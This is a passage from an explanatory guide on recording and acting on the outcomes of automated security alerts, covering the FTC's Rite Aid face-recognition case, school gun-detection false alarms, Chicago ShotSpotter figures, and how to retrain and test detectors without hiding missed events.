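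Sending cars before the review is finished also has risks. Cars speeding to a false alert can hit someone, and officers already on their way may find it hard to stop expecting a gun. A school system with 100 false alerts a week couldn't send cars early to every one, but it could do so only for alerts that a reviewer has opened and can't quickly dismiss.

An officer already stationed in the school can reach the scene so quickly that there is little time to send a correction, so the first message has to include the picture, the alert's status and the reviewer's doubts. If the status is still "awaiting review", the officer can move towards the location while staying on the line with the reviewer, who may see in the next few seconds of video that the student is eating.

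## How the outcome of each alert is recorded

Once an alert is over, someone should record what it turned out to be. Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. In a December 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the chain's staff often failed to record the outcomes of alerts. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them.

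### What the FTC alleges about Rite Aid

The FTC's complaint (2023) describes a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, mostly suspected of theft or other crimes in Rite Aid's shops. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Many of the pictures were blurry or badly lit.

When the software matched a customer to someone on the watchlist, staff received the two pictures and an instruction on their phones, generally without a confidence score. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify". Staff then had to ask the person to leave, and call the police if the person refused.

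Between December 2019 and July 2020, over 5,000 alerts came from shops more than 100 miles from the shop that had enrolled the person. One enrolment produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country. Staff told some customers to leave because of these alerts.

Over 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant alert for the same enrolment that one person could hardly have caused both. Distance alone doesn't prove a match wrong, since shoplifters can travel, but with so little time between the alerts, at least one in each pair must be false. The times and places don't show which, so someone in the shop had to find out.

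The shop staff were badly placed to do so. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company rarely had any record that employees had received it. The training covered the app and how to enrol people, but not how to compare two faces. Staff were supposed to call out the suspect's name, but most enrolments had no name. In one case, they called the police about a Black woman whose watchlist match was, in employees' words, "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

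Rite Aid's first system had no way to record outcomes. Its second system let employees "resolve" an alert, for instance by marking it "Bad Match" or recording that they had asked the customer to leave. Company policy required employees to resolve every alert, but the FTC alleges that nobody enforced the policy and that staff left about two thirds of alerts unresolved.

A Rite Aid shop in the Bronx, New York, added a person's picture to the watchlist on 16 May 2020. By July the picture had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of Rite Aid's total for the period, and more than 99% of them came from the Los Angeles area. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, or roughly 30, and marked all of them "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the picture on the watchlist.

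Incomplete records also make it hard to estimate how many alerts are false. Suppose a chain has 900 alerts and staff resolve 300, marking half of them as bad matches. The share of false alerts could be anywhere from 17%, if the other 600 were all correct, to 83%, if they were all wrong. The 50% among the resolved alerts is a fair estimate only if staff were equally likely to report good and bad matches. They might report mistakes more often because mistakes annoy them, or less often because they walk away.

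The FTC could still see a pattern in these patchy records. When an alert instructed staff to observe a customer or offer service, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing. This pattern would not have been visible if staff had used the app to record only whether the match was right.

### What the order requires

The FTC's order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The FTC issued it on 5 March 2024, after a federal judge approved the settlement. Rite Aid paid no fine, according to a law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). The order's record-keeping rules cover any other biometric surveillance of customers, and would cover face recognition if Rite Aid brought it back after the ban.

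Under those rules, Rite Aid must document any decision that an alert was inaccurate and any action staff took because of the alert. At least once a month, it must look for watchlist pictures linked to two or more inaccurate alerts and remove them. That rule would have led Rite Aid to remove the Bronx picture at the first review. The company must train staff every year, including on people's tendency to trust a machine's answer. It must also test the system every year in realistic conditions and measure how often it is wrong, using evidence other than the software's own output, such as an identity document.

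The order requires Rite Aid to document "any" determination of whether an alert was inaccurate, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to make one. If staff never did, no picture would reach two inaccurate alerts, and the monthly review would remove no pictures on that ground. The order's complaints procedure partly addresses this, because the company must investigate every complaint and decide whether the alert was right.

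### Six things to record

The suspected gun at the invented Hillside High School might end with this outcome record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the detector claimed | Object resembling a long gun in one person's right hand |
| What was found | Clarinet |
| How someone established this | Reviewer answered "can't tell"; the music teacher then saw the student put the instrument in its case |
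| What action followed | A guard stopped the student for about a minute; nobody called the police |
| Who was affected | One student, stopped in front of classmates; school told the parents |
| Suspected cause | Student carried the clarinet level, with motion blur around the hands (reviewer's guess) |

The third entry shows how reliable the second is. A "no gun" finding is most reliable from a guard who looked in the bag, less reliable from a reviewer who had a dark image, and least reliable from an officer who arrived to an empty corridor.

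The cause of a false alert can remain in dispute. In the Kenwood High School case, an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag of chips and other problems with the image. Maryland's inspector general for education said the software hadn't reacted to the bag and pointed instead to the position and angle of the student's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported. Which explanation an engineer accepted would determine whether they collected pictures of shiny bags or of hands. The record should keep both explanations, and who offered each, until somebody tests them.

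Kenwood also shows why a record has to stay open after a cancellation. After reviewers cancelled the alert, "No further action was taken in the Omnilert system", according to Baltimore County Public Schools. Anyone counting outcomes from that system alone would see a cancelled alert but not that police later handcuffed students. Taki Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped him.

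### Wrong, harmless, late or unresolved

The record also needs a short outcome code so that somebody can count the results. Five codes cover most alerts:

| Outcome code | Gun camera | Face match | "Door forced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, action needed | Student carrying a pistol | Customer under a current ban | Burglar with a crowbar |
| Correct, harmless | Toy gun, or an authorised armed guard | Customer whose ban has ended | Caretaker with a key |
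| Correct, too late | Gunman had already fired and left | Banned customer identified on video after leaving | Burglar seen on video, already gone |
| Wrong | Clarinet | A different person | Faulty contact; the door never opened |
| Unresolved | Person left before anyone saw the object clearly | Person left before anyone checked who they were | Empty stairs and no video |

The wording of the alert determines whether a toy gun belongs in the second row or the fourth. An alert for an "object resembling a gun" is correct if the object is a realistic toy, but an alert for a "firearm" is wrong. Two suppliers with identical software could therefore report different error rates because one words its alerts more cautiously.

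The record of an alert coded "too late" also needs the time of each step, because the code doesn't show whether the camera, the reviewer or the drive to the scene caused the delay. A late alert can still be useful, for example if it gives police a picture of the gunman they are looking for.

People often record unresolved alerts under another outcome. The Metropolitan Police, for example, count "unconfirmed" alerts as true. Counting them as wrong would be no better.

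Some invented totals show how much the choice of category matters. Suppose a school system codes 200 gun alerts:

| Outcome code | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Correct, action needed | 3 |
| Correct, too late | 1 |
| Correct, harmless | 12 |
| Wrong | 160 |
| Unresolved | 24 |

The school sent police to four alerts, or 2%, but 16, or 8%, were correct. If all the unresolved alerts were also correct, the figure would be 20%. Between 80% and 92% of alerts were therefore false. A newspaper that reported "98% of alerts false" would be wrongly counting every alert that didn't lead to a police response as false.

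### Under 1% in Baltimore County

Baltimore County reported that fewer than 1% of its Omnilert alerts required a call to the police. The rest could include software errors, harmless guns, and students who walked away before anyone could tell what they were holding.

The 1% isn't necessarily all guns either, because staff call the police when they think they see a weapon, and they can be mistaken. It's also unclear whether the 1% includes Kenwood, where the police came even though reviewers had decided that the alert didn't need them. It would be included if the count is based on police visits rather than reviewers' decisions.

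The figure measures workload. Staff looked at more than 99 alerts for every one they thought the police should know about. A school system deciding whether to buy the software should want to know that, but it needs a different count to find out how often the software is wrong.

### Apprehensions after ZeroEyes alerts

A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients across the country in 2026. The executive said more than 160 of those alerts led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to arrest them.

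That is about 4% of alerts, and these had already passed the company's human reviewers. The other 96% were not necessarily false. Police would make no apprehension if the alert was for a security guard with a licensed pistol, a student with a toy gun, or a gunman who drove away before they came.

Some of the 4,000 may not have been gun reports. The Las Vegas school in KTNV's story reported no "real activations" but said ZeroEyes notifies it of anything "somewhat suspicious". If the company counts such messages as client alerts, the 4% combines warnings about guns with warnings about other things that looked suspicious.

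An apprehension also doesn't show that there was a gun. Police at Kenwood handcuffed students over a bag of chips, and that incident would probably have been recorded as a success in a count like this one. The true share of ZeroEyes alerts that involved a gun could therefore be above or below 4%. The company could resolve this by publishing how many of the 4,000 alerts involved a real gun, a replica, some other object or something that was never identified.

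### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago has more detailed figures on ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound. Its microphones pick up loud bangs, the company's reviewers listen to the recordings, and the city's emergency centre sends police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, using the codes that officers reported after each visit.

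| Police outcome code | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Other crime | 948 | 1.9% |
| Non-criminal incident with a report | 287 | 0.6% |
| "Other Police Service" | 29,480 | 58.8% |
| Other miscellaneous codes | 6,559 | 13.1% |
| No code | 8,346 | 16.6% |

The inspector general concluded that police responses to the alerts rarely produced evidence of a gun crime. EFF (2021), a digital rights group, went further, saying the findings indicated that the technology was "inaccurate". The codes can't establish that. If someone fires twice from a car and drives off, officers may find an empty street, and they would probably record the alert the same way as one caused by a firecracker.

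How many alerts were real gunshots depends on how often a real shooting leaves evidence that officers find. If every gun-related code followed from a real gunshot alert, then

share of alerts that were real = share with evidence / chance of finding evidence after a real shot.

If officers find evidence after 80% of real shootings, about 11% of alerts are real (9.1% / 0.8). If they find it after only 20%, about 45% are real. Chicago's data don't include an estimate of how often officers find evidence after a real shooting, so the data are consistent with a poor detector, a mediocre one, or even a good one if officers find evidence rarely enough.

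The gun-related codes have problems too. The inspector general counted every homicide as a gun crime, although about one in ten Chicago homicides in 2020 wasn't a shooting. The count also left out 766 alerts coded as criminal damage to a vehicle or other property, and some of that damage could have been bullet holes. Including all 766 would raise the gun-related share from 9.1% to 10.6%.

An officer can also find a gun that had nothing to do with the sound. In one case, police on their way to an alert stopped a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. Finding the pistol was useful, but it wasn't enough to show that anyone had fired it.

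The gun-related share also depends on which alerts are included in the total, and rises to 10.9% when those with no code are left out. The analysis included alerts tagged as duplicates, so one shooting could count several times. A police chief can count alerts to see how many visits the system causes, but counting incidents would be better for judging how many shootings it finds.

The inspector general's conclusion still matters because Chicago had a three-year, $33 million contract, and a system that correctly detects gunshots but seldom leads police to a victim, a suspect or a shell casing may be a poor purchase. EFF's claim that the system is ineffective at fighting gun crime is therefore better supported than its claim about accuracy, although these codes don't count any shootings the system deterred.

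Unresolved alerts can also harm people who had nothing to do with them. The inspector general read a sample of 72 reports of police stops that mentioned ShotSpotter. In ten, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop. One report described a man with a heavy object in his hoodie pocket. Officers thought it might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but they searched him and found no weapon. If police never learned what caused most of those alerts, the count was evidence only that the system often reported gunfire there.

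### Why reports get lost

The FTC doesn't explain why Rite Aid's staff skipped so many reports, but the extra work is an obvious possible reason. In the hypothetical school system with 102 alerts a week, filling in a two-minute form for each alert would take staff 3.4 hours a week. Recording each outcome with a single three-second tap would take about five minutes a week.

People also stop reporting when their reports change nothing. Rite Aid's employees complained about false alerts for people enrolled in distant shops, yet the company allegedly kept such enrolments active. An employee who has marked the same picture "Bad Match" ten times has little reason to do it again. Even a short reply, such as "picture removed", would show that somebody had read the report.

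Fear of blame is harder to remove. An employee who ordered the wrong customer out of the shop can't report the software's mistake without revealing their own. Suppliers have a commercial reason to avoid the word "false", and ZeroEyes did not accept that it had made an error when its reviewers mistook a clarinet for a rifle. Everyone could still agree that the object was a clarinet, so the form should ask first what the object was and leave the question of fault to a later review. An employer can promise not to punish honest mistakes, but that shouldn't protect someone who is told to observe a customer but throws them out instead.

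The supplier records what the software detected, and the police record what they found. Because these records are kept in separate systems, some police reports can't be linked to an alert even when everyone completes their reports. In Chicago, a shared event number was supposed to link the two, but the inspector general could match only 1,056 alerts to reports of police stops. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert.

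Some of the 1,366 reports described the general level of gunfire in an area. But in 13 of the 72 that the inspector general sampled, officers had written the correct alert number in the text and filed the report under a different number. In about 80% of the successful matches, officers had written only the last five of the ten digits, and the analysts had to reconstruct the rest. The inspector general warned that if missing or unmatched records partly explained the low numbers, the department's record-keeping was obstructing meaningful analysis. Software that copied the alert number into the dispatch record and the officer's report would prevent many of these errors.

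### One tap, then a correction

The easiest time to record an outcome is when the reviewer closes the alert. The screen could show the five codes as buttons and close the alert when the reviewer presses one. It shouldn't preselect a code, because a busy reviewer will accept whatever is already there. The reviewer can add details such as the suspected cause later.

Requiring a code doesn't guarantee a useful one. Chicago has a code for 83% of its alerts, but most of those are "Other Police Service", which covers almost anything. "Unresolved" could become a similar catch-all. A follow-up question with three or four buttons, such as "person left" or "picture too dark", would at least show why nobody could resolve the alert.

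The reviewer's code should be provisional, because the reviewer has seen only pictures. After a visit, the responder could receive the alert's picture with the question "What was the object?" and buttons for a real gun, a toy or replica, something else, and "didn't find it". An answer of "didn't find it" should leave the alert unresolved rather than mark it as false.

Corrections should be added to the record without overwriting the original outcome. Suppose a reviewer cancels an alert, judging the object to be an umbrella, and that afternoon a teacher finds a rifle in a locker. Changing the outcome code to "correct" would hide the reviewer's mistake, which matters more than the software's success. Responders rarely visit the scene of a cancelled alert, so they seldom correct the record. A second person could recheck five chosen at random from the 100 or so alerts cancelled each week.

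### A route for the person wrongly flagged

A customer mistaken for a known shoplifter often has the best evidence that the match is wrong, because she knows who she is. But the FTC alleges that Rite Aid didn't tell customers it used face recognition and that it told staff not to reveal this. A customer who thinks an employee disliked her can complain about the employee, but she won't know to report a false match.

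Some complaints were useful anyway. Rite Aid learned from them and other sources that employees without authorisation or training were using the system. Several customers said they believed the stops were due to racial profiling. The company could have compared such complaints with its own data, in which low-scoring matches were more common in shops in mainly Black or Asian areas. According to the FTC, low-scoring matches were more likely to be false, but Rite Aid didn't change its policies.

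The order would make such errors easier to report. If an alert leads staff to take an action that could cause someone physical, financial or reputational harm, Rite Aid must give that person written notice beforehand or, if that isn't feasible, at the time. The notice must state when and where the alert occurred, what staff did and how the alert led to it, and include contact details for complaints. The company may omit the notice if safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent it. It must confirm receipt of a complaint within seven days and answer within another 30, stating whether the alert was inaccurate and how the company reached that conclusion.

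A card with the alert number would be enough in a shop, and a school could send the same information to a student's parents. Whoever handles a complaint can then use the number to match the complaint to the right record. That person shouldn't be the employee who made the stop. If the customer has to prove who she is, staff can check an identity document without copying it, so she doesn't have to give the shop more personal data to correct its mistake.

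The number of complaints can be much lower than the number of errors. A shopper whom a guard quietly follows may never notice, and a teenager whom police have just searched may not want to deal with the school again. Complaints are most useful for correcting individual records and finding problems that staff didn't report.

### How long to keep the pictures

If a shop deletes the pictures the next day, nobody can check a complaint that arrives a week later, but keeping them for years builds up a collection of pictures of innocent people that someone could steal or misuse. The FTC's order generally limits Rite Aid to keeping any biometric information for five years, and forbids keeping it longer than its purpose requires. Five years would be hard to justify for a picture of a child whom the software mistook for a shoplifter.

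The shop could base a more reasonable period on the complaints procedure. If people have 60 days to complain and the shop takes 37 days to answer, the most Rite Aid is allowed, it needs to keep the pictures for 97 days. It can then delete them unless a complaint, lawsuit or police investigation is still open.

The outcome code, camera, time and software version can stay on file much longer, because they are enough to count errors and contain no faces. Engineers may still want the picture of the clarinet to improve the detector, but they don't need the student's face, so a crop of the instrument and the hands would often be enough.

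## How feedback corrects the system

Rite Aid's staff marked the Bronx picture "Bad Match" about 30 times, but it stayed on the watchlist. A record of false alerts helps only if somebody uses it to repair something. It is usually better to try retraining the software last, because cleaning a lens or fixing a door contact is cheaper and less likely to make the detector miss a real event.

### A month with 480 false alerts

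Suppose a group of schools receives 500 gun alerts in a month. Of these, 480 are false, and three cameras produced 300 of the false ones.

Someone should first sort the false alerts by camera, then by their position in the picture. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) did this for a drone detector and found that its false detections clustered in particular parts of each camera's view. Most of these areas contained reflections, irregular textures or fine background detail. In the schools, the sorting might give this result:

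| Camera | False alerts | Position and time | Cause | Smallest fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | All over the picture, after dark | Dirty lens scatters the light | Clean the lens |
| 8 | 100 | One corner, all day | Rack of hockey sticks | Move the rack |
| 12 | 60 | Glass doors, 3 to 4 p.m. | Reflected sun | Turn the camera slightly |

The schools could instead raise the threshold on every camera. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* shows what that can cost. Raising one detector's threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 cut false alarms from 2.4% to 0.7% of the harmless images, but the share of fire and smoke images it missed rose from 4.3% to 17.3%. If the gun detector responded in the same way, the two options would compare like this:

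| | Alerts | False | Correct | Precision | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 480 | 20 | 4% | 0.9 |
| Three cameras repaired | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Threshold raised instead | 157 | 140 | 17.3 | 11% | 3.6 |

The higher threshold would make the detector miss almost three more real events a month. It looks like the better choice to anyone who sees only the alerts, because it gives fewer of them and slightly better precision. The repairs would not make the detector miss any more real events, so they would be worthwhile even if they removed only 200 of the 300 false alerts.

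At 20 seconds per alert, the repairs save reviewers just 100 minutes a month. They probably help more by stopping reviewers from expecting camera 8 to be wrong. Without the repairs, reviewers who have seen 100 alerts about hockey sticks might cancel the next one without noticing the student beside the rack.

The same approach works for other alerts. A technician can repair a loose door contact, and a manager can correct a holiday schedule. Removing one blurred watchlist picture may stop a thousand false face alerts. Raising the match threshold instead would also lose correct matches to the good pictures.

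Repairs can also cause missed events. If someone turns Camera 12, it may no longer cover the doors, so staff should carry a replica gun through its view before they close the job.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

A quicker fix is to set the software to ignore something, such as the corner of camera 8's picture. The false alerts stop the same day, but so do any real ones from that corner, and the exclusion may stay in place after the rack is gone.

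Computer security teams have the same problem with the rules that search their logs for attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules. People had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The paper estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular method of attack.

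Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's explanation is that someone is responsible for adding an exclusion when false alarms arrive, but no one is responsible for removing it. An attacker may also be able to exploit an exclusion. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would let through a program with no special privileges if it used the right filename. Similarly, a student who learned which corner of the corridor the software ignores could avoid detection there.

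Each exclusion should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. If the rack is still there after three months, someone can renew the exclusion, but it should lapse if nobody does.

### How factories manage repeat alarms

Refineries and chemical plants have standard methods for dealing with repeat alarms. Two of the main guides are the ISA-18.2 standard from the International Society of Automation and Publication 191, *Alarm Systems*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The current edition of *Alarm Systems* is from 2024.

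ISA's *Alarm Management Questions That Everyone Asks* defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By that definition, a "door held" message that arrives with every Tuesday delivery and nobody acts on belongs in a log, not on a reviewer's screen.

Plant engineers list the sources that produce the most alarms, which they call "bad actors". In the schools, the list would start with cameras 3, 8 and 12, which produce at least 60% of all alerts. In a university thesis, Snelgar traced the causes of one site's worst alarms over six months, identified improvements, and projected that they could cut the site's alarm rate by 40%.

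Some industry guidance also sets targets for how many alarms one person should receive. *Alarm Management by Numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, puts the most an operator can manage at an average of 12 an hour. EEMUA recommends a lower rate of less than one every ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met EEMUA's rate. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead Process Safety Metrics* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", which ends when the rate drops below five. A monitoring centre could use such a limit to decide when to call in a second reviewer.

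Security systems can meet these targets and still perform badly. If the schools' 500 alerts arrive over 160 school hours, reviewers receive about three an hour. That is well below Emerson's limit, but 96% of the alerts are false. A plant alarm usually means that a measured value, such as pressure, has passed a set threshold, whereas a gun alert depends on how software classifies an image. Schools therefore need to track precision as well as the alert rate.

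The plant guides also set rules for who may change an alarm. In ISA (2022), monitoring leads either to maintenance or to "management of change". Cleaning camera 3 is maintenance because it returns the camera to the condition the school approved. Raising the threshold falls under management of change because it alters what the school approved, so someone with authority should sign it off. The record should give the old and new settings, the reason, the test results and a date for checking whether the change worked.

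According to ISA's *From Alarm Floods to Highly Protected Status*, most companies start by removing "bad actors", the alarms that go off too often, without first setting guidelines or goals. The chemical company Solvay instead reviewed its existing alarms and looked for missing ones. A school that reviews only its false alerts would not look for missing alerts.

### Choosing examples for retraining

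After the repairs, 180 false alerts remain. If they come from many cameras and involve similar objects, such as umbrellas, the weakness is probably in the detector.

Even then, a simpler software change may be enough. The software could wait to raise an alert until it has found the same object in several video frames, which would filter out brief reflections. For guns, the number of frames has to be small, because a student may show a pistol for less than a second.

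To retrain the detector, developers add hard negatives, which are pictures in which it wrongly reported a gun, and label them as containing no gun. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, for example, was trained partly on pictures of handheld phones, wallets, banknotes and cards. Whenever it reported a weapon in one of these, the training process counted an error and adjusted the network.

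Training a detector on too many pictures that don't contain its target can make it miss more real targets. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) trained two detectors of river litter, varying the share of training pictures without litter from 0% to 40%. Both detectors found the most litter at 20%. Above that share they missed more litter, and at 30% and 40% their false detections also rose again.

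Camera 8's 100 false alerts all show the same rack, so training the detector on all of them would mostly teach it about that rack. A few pictures for each cause, taken from as many cameras as possible, should be more useful.

The training labels must describe what the picture shows, not whether the school needed to respond. Suppose a reviewer correctly records a realistic toy pistol as harmless, and a developer turns that record into the label "no gun". The network then learns to ignore objects that look like pistols. The same would happen if the developer gave that label to a police officer's holstered gun. The developer should label both objects as guns or leave them out of the training data, and the school can deal with authorised officers in its response rules.

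When people dispute what a picture shows, the developer can ask several people to label the object without seeing each other's answers. If they still disagree and the object was never found, the picture should stay out of the training set. To settle a dispute about what triggered an alert, such as the one at Kenwood, someone could photograph the same pose with and without the bag of chips, in different light, and see which pictures the detector flags.

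### What retraining has achieved

The published example closest to security feedback comes from an underground mine. *MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches for breaches of 35 safety rules, such as working without a helmet. Inspectors corrected the labels on uncertain and wrongly judged clips, and the developers added 500 clips to the training set in each of four rounds. Accuracy rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a version without the new clips stayed at about 69.90%. The clips came from the mine where the system would be used, so the gain may not carry over to another mine.

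*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) reports a larger gain for a detector of bio-digesters, which produce gas from organic waste. Its developers added 200 hard negatives over two rounds. The detector's score, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26 to 0.29 after the first 100 and to 0.59 after the second 100. During these rounds, reviewers also found real sites that were missing from the database, so the hard negatives may not explain the whole improvement.

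Some systems retrain without any human labels. *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns how customers normally move and flags unusual movements. Once or twice a day, the software retrained on footage it had itself classified as normal. The retrained versions beat the originals in 91.6% of comparisons.

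The software may treat a theft it missed as normal behaviour and become more likely to miss the next one. Yao and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the threshold for "normal" fixed, mixing known examples of theft into every training round and updating only at set times. When they let the threshold change after each round, their main accuracy measures improved by 1–2%, but the false alarm rate fluctuated considerably.

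A few detectors can accept a correction without retraining. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a factory inspection system that keeps a store of what normal products look like. When the system makes a mistake, a quality engineer can correct the store. Each correction changes what the system detects, so the corrected system needs the same tests as a new version.

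### Testing and releasing a new version

A retrained detector should be shown to work at sites that supplied none of its training images. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested software that detects unusual events in surveillance video. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real events missed equals the share of ordinary footage wrongly flagged. This rate averaged 0.349 when the training and test videos came from the same collection, and 0.502 when they came from different ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

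The new version also needs a test on real guns. The supplier can keep a set of gun videos that it never uses for training and run both versions on all of them. Even if the totals are close, such as 95 of 100 for the old version and 94 for the new one, the new version may have found five pistols that the old one missed and missed six rifles that the old one found. Someone should therefore watch every clip in which only the old version found the gun.

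An overall target can hide this kind of failure. With the threshold set to catch 95% of fire and smoke images overall, the detectors in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* caught only about 92% and 91% of the images that showed smoke alone. Catching almost every image that showed both offset these misses. Smoke alone may be the first sign of a fire, just as a barely visible pistol may be the first sign of a shooting.

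The supplier should choose a threshold for the new version using one month's alerts and test it on the next month's. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes software that screens online content, follows this procedure. Testing the threshold on the month used to choose it would overstate how well it works on new alerts.

The new version can then run silently beside the old one. Reviewers check the alerts from both versions, but only the old version can trigger a response, unless a reviewer confirms a gun that the old version missed. If the results are good, one school switches first and the others follow. The supplier should keep the old software and its threshold ready, and agree beforehand on what would make everyone switch back, such as the new version missing two staged guns that the old one found.

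This procedure can't keep pace with systems that retrain constantly. In *YUTELA*, Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues (2026) ran a surveillance system on 31 cameras at four public sites, with a separate model for each camera. The system retrained itself 101 times in 170 hours, or about 14 times a day. Retraining took little computing, but no school could watch the lost clips from 14 new versions a day. Automatic tests would have to block any version that finds fewer of the known guns.

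### Why feedback rarely reveals missed events

Reviewers mostly see what the detector flagged. *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls their feedback "one-sided" because they mark false positives but provide no labels for missed events. A school could retrain its detector on thousands of reviewed alerts without including any guns that the software missed.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines on cases that never receive a label. Labeling a random sample of the objects that the detector didn't flag would remedy this, but for guns the sample has to be enormous.

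If a share p of the unflagged objects are guns, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen objects is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

When a test produces no false alarms, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 3 divided by the hours tested. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) makes this calculation for a camera-tampering detector that raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. The true rate could still be as high as 3 / 9.09, or 0.33 an hour, which is almost eight a day.

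Suppose reviewers check 10,000 unflagged objects and find no guns. The upper bound on the rate of guns among unflagged objects is then 3 in 10,000, or 30 in 100,000. But in the hypothetical school system, only two in every 100,000 objects were guns, so a school should expect to find none in the sample even if its detector misses every gun.

That system's detector missed one gun per million objects. To show that it misses no more than this, reviewers would have to check about three million unflagged objects without finding a gun. At three seconds per object, the check would take 2,500 hours.

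Random checks are more practical for common events, such as people climbing a fence. Reviewers can check more of the objects that scored just below the threshold, provided they correct for the uneven sampling. *PinSieve* does this by weighting each item by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers check one in ten of the objects just below the threshold and find one real intruder, that intruder counts as ten. If the detector correctly flagged 40 intruders in the same period, the estimated miss rate is 10 / (40 + 10), or 20%.

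The estimated miss rate becomes unstable when some objects have a very small chance of being selected for review. If reviewers also check one in 1,000 of the remaining objects and find one intruder, the estimate jumps to 96%. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights to reduce this problem, but this can make the estimate too low.

### Staged tests and other ways to find misses

Staged tests let a school estimate the detector's miss rate without waiting for real guns, which rarely appear. If staff carry replicas past the cameras 60 times and the detector flags every one, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 5%.

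The bound applies only to the conditions tested. If the 60 trials included ten in each of six conditions, such as daylight, darkness and a crowded corridor, the bound for each condition alone is about 26%. Staff may also hold a replica more visibly than a student would hold a real gun.

In Yao and colleagues' shoplifting experiments, one model scored 88.10 out of 100 on thefts that researchers acted out and 61.35 on real thefts from the same shop, on a scale where guessing scores 50. A detector can therefore do much better on staged events than on real ones, so a staged test is more useful for identifying bad detectors than for confirming good ones.

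People who watch independently of the software can also find violations it misses. During a four-month trial at the mine, staff confirmed 96 violations. The software alone found 64, inspectors alone found seven, and both found 25. The software therefore missed seven of the 96, or 7%, but its true miss rate could be higher, because the total leaves out violations that nobody noticed and most of the 96 were counted only because the software found them.

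A fairer estimate of the miss rate uses only the 32 violations that inspectors found. The software missed seven of these, or 22%. Even this figure may be too low, because violations that are hard for people to see may also be hard for software to detect. The inspectors also watched for only 18 hours a day.

Schools can't have people watch every camera, but they learn of guns in other ways, such as when a teacher finds one in a bag. Each time, someone should check whether the gun was ever in view of a camera running the detector. If it was, they should review the footage carefully, because it shows a real miss. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix every miss. The worst misses in the fire and smoke tests had a score of zero, so only better training or a better view could have fixed them.

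### When reviewers repeat the detector's errors

Reviewers who trust the detector too much pass on its mistakes as training labels. The over-trusting reviewer in the earlier example confirmed 1.8 real guns and 20 harmless objects as guns each week. If the supplier retrains on these confirmations, 92% of its new "gun" pictures show harmless objects, and the detector learns to make the same mistakes with higher confidence.

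Even the better reviewer in that example confirmed two harmless objects as guns, along with 1.8 real guns, so just over half of the new "gun" pictures would still show harmless objects. Suppliers should therefore use a picture as an example of a real gun only if someone found the gun or the picture is unmistakable.

Deference also distorts the measured results. If the school counts every confirmed alert as correct, the detector will seem to improve as its reviewers become less careful. With the over-trusting reviewer, its precision would appear to be 21%, although it is really 2%.

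Blind re-review can expose alerts that the first reviewers wrongly confirmed. A second group of reviewers looks at a sample of old alerts mixed with unflagged pictures, without knowing which pictures the detector flagged or what the first reviewers decided. For example, the second group might see no gun in 40 of 100 pictures that the first reviewers confirmed.

Some of these disagreements are normal, because people disagree about unclear pictures. To find out how many, the school can have the first reviewers also judge a similar set blind. If the two groups disagree on only 15 of the pictures that the first reviewers call guns, the other 25 disagreements probably came from deference. A clarinet held like a rifle can still fool both groups, so the sample should include some alerts where a responder found the object.

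### Who fixes what, and what the reporter hears

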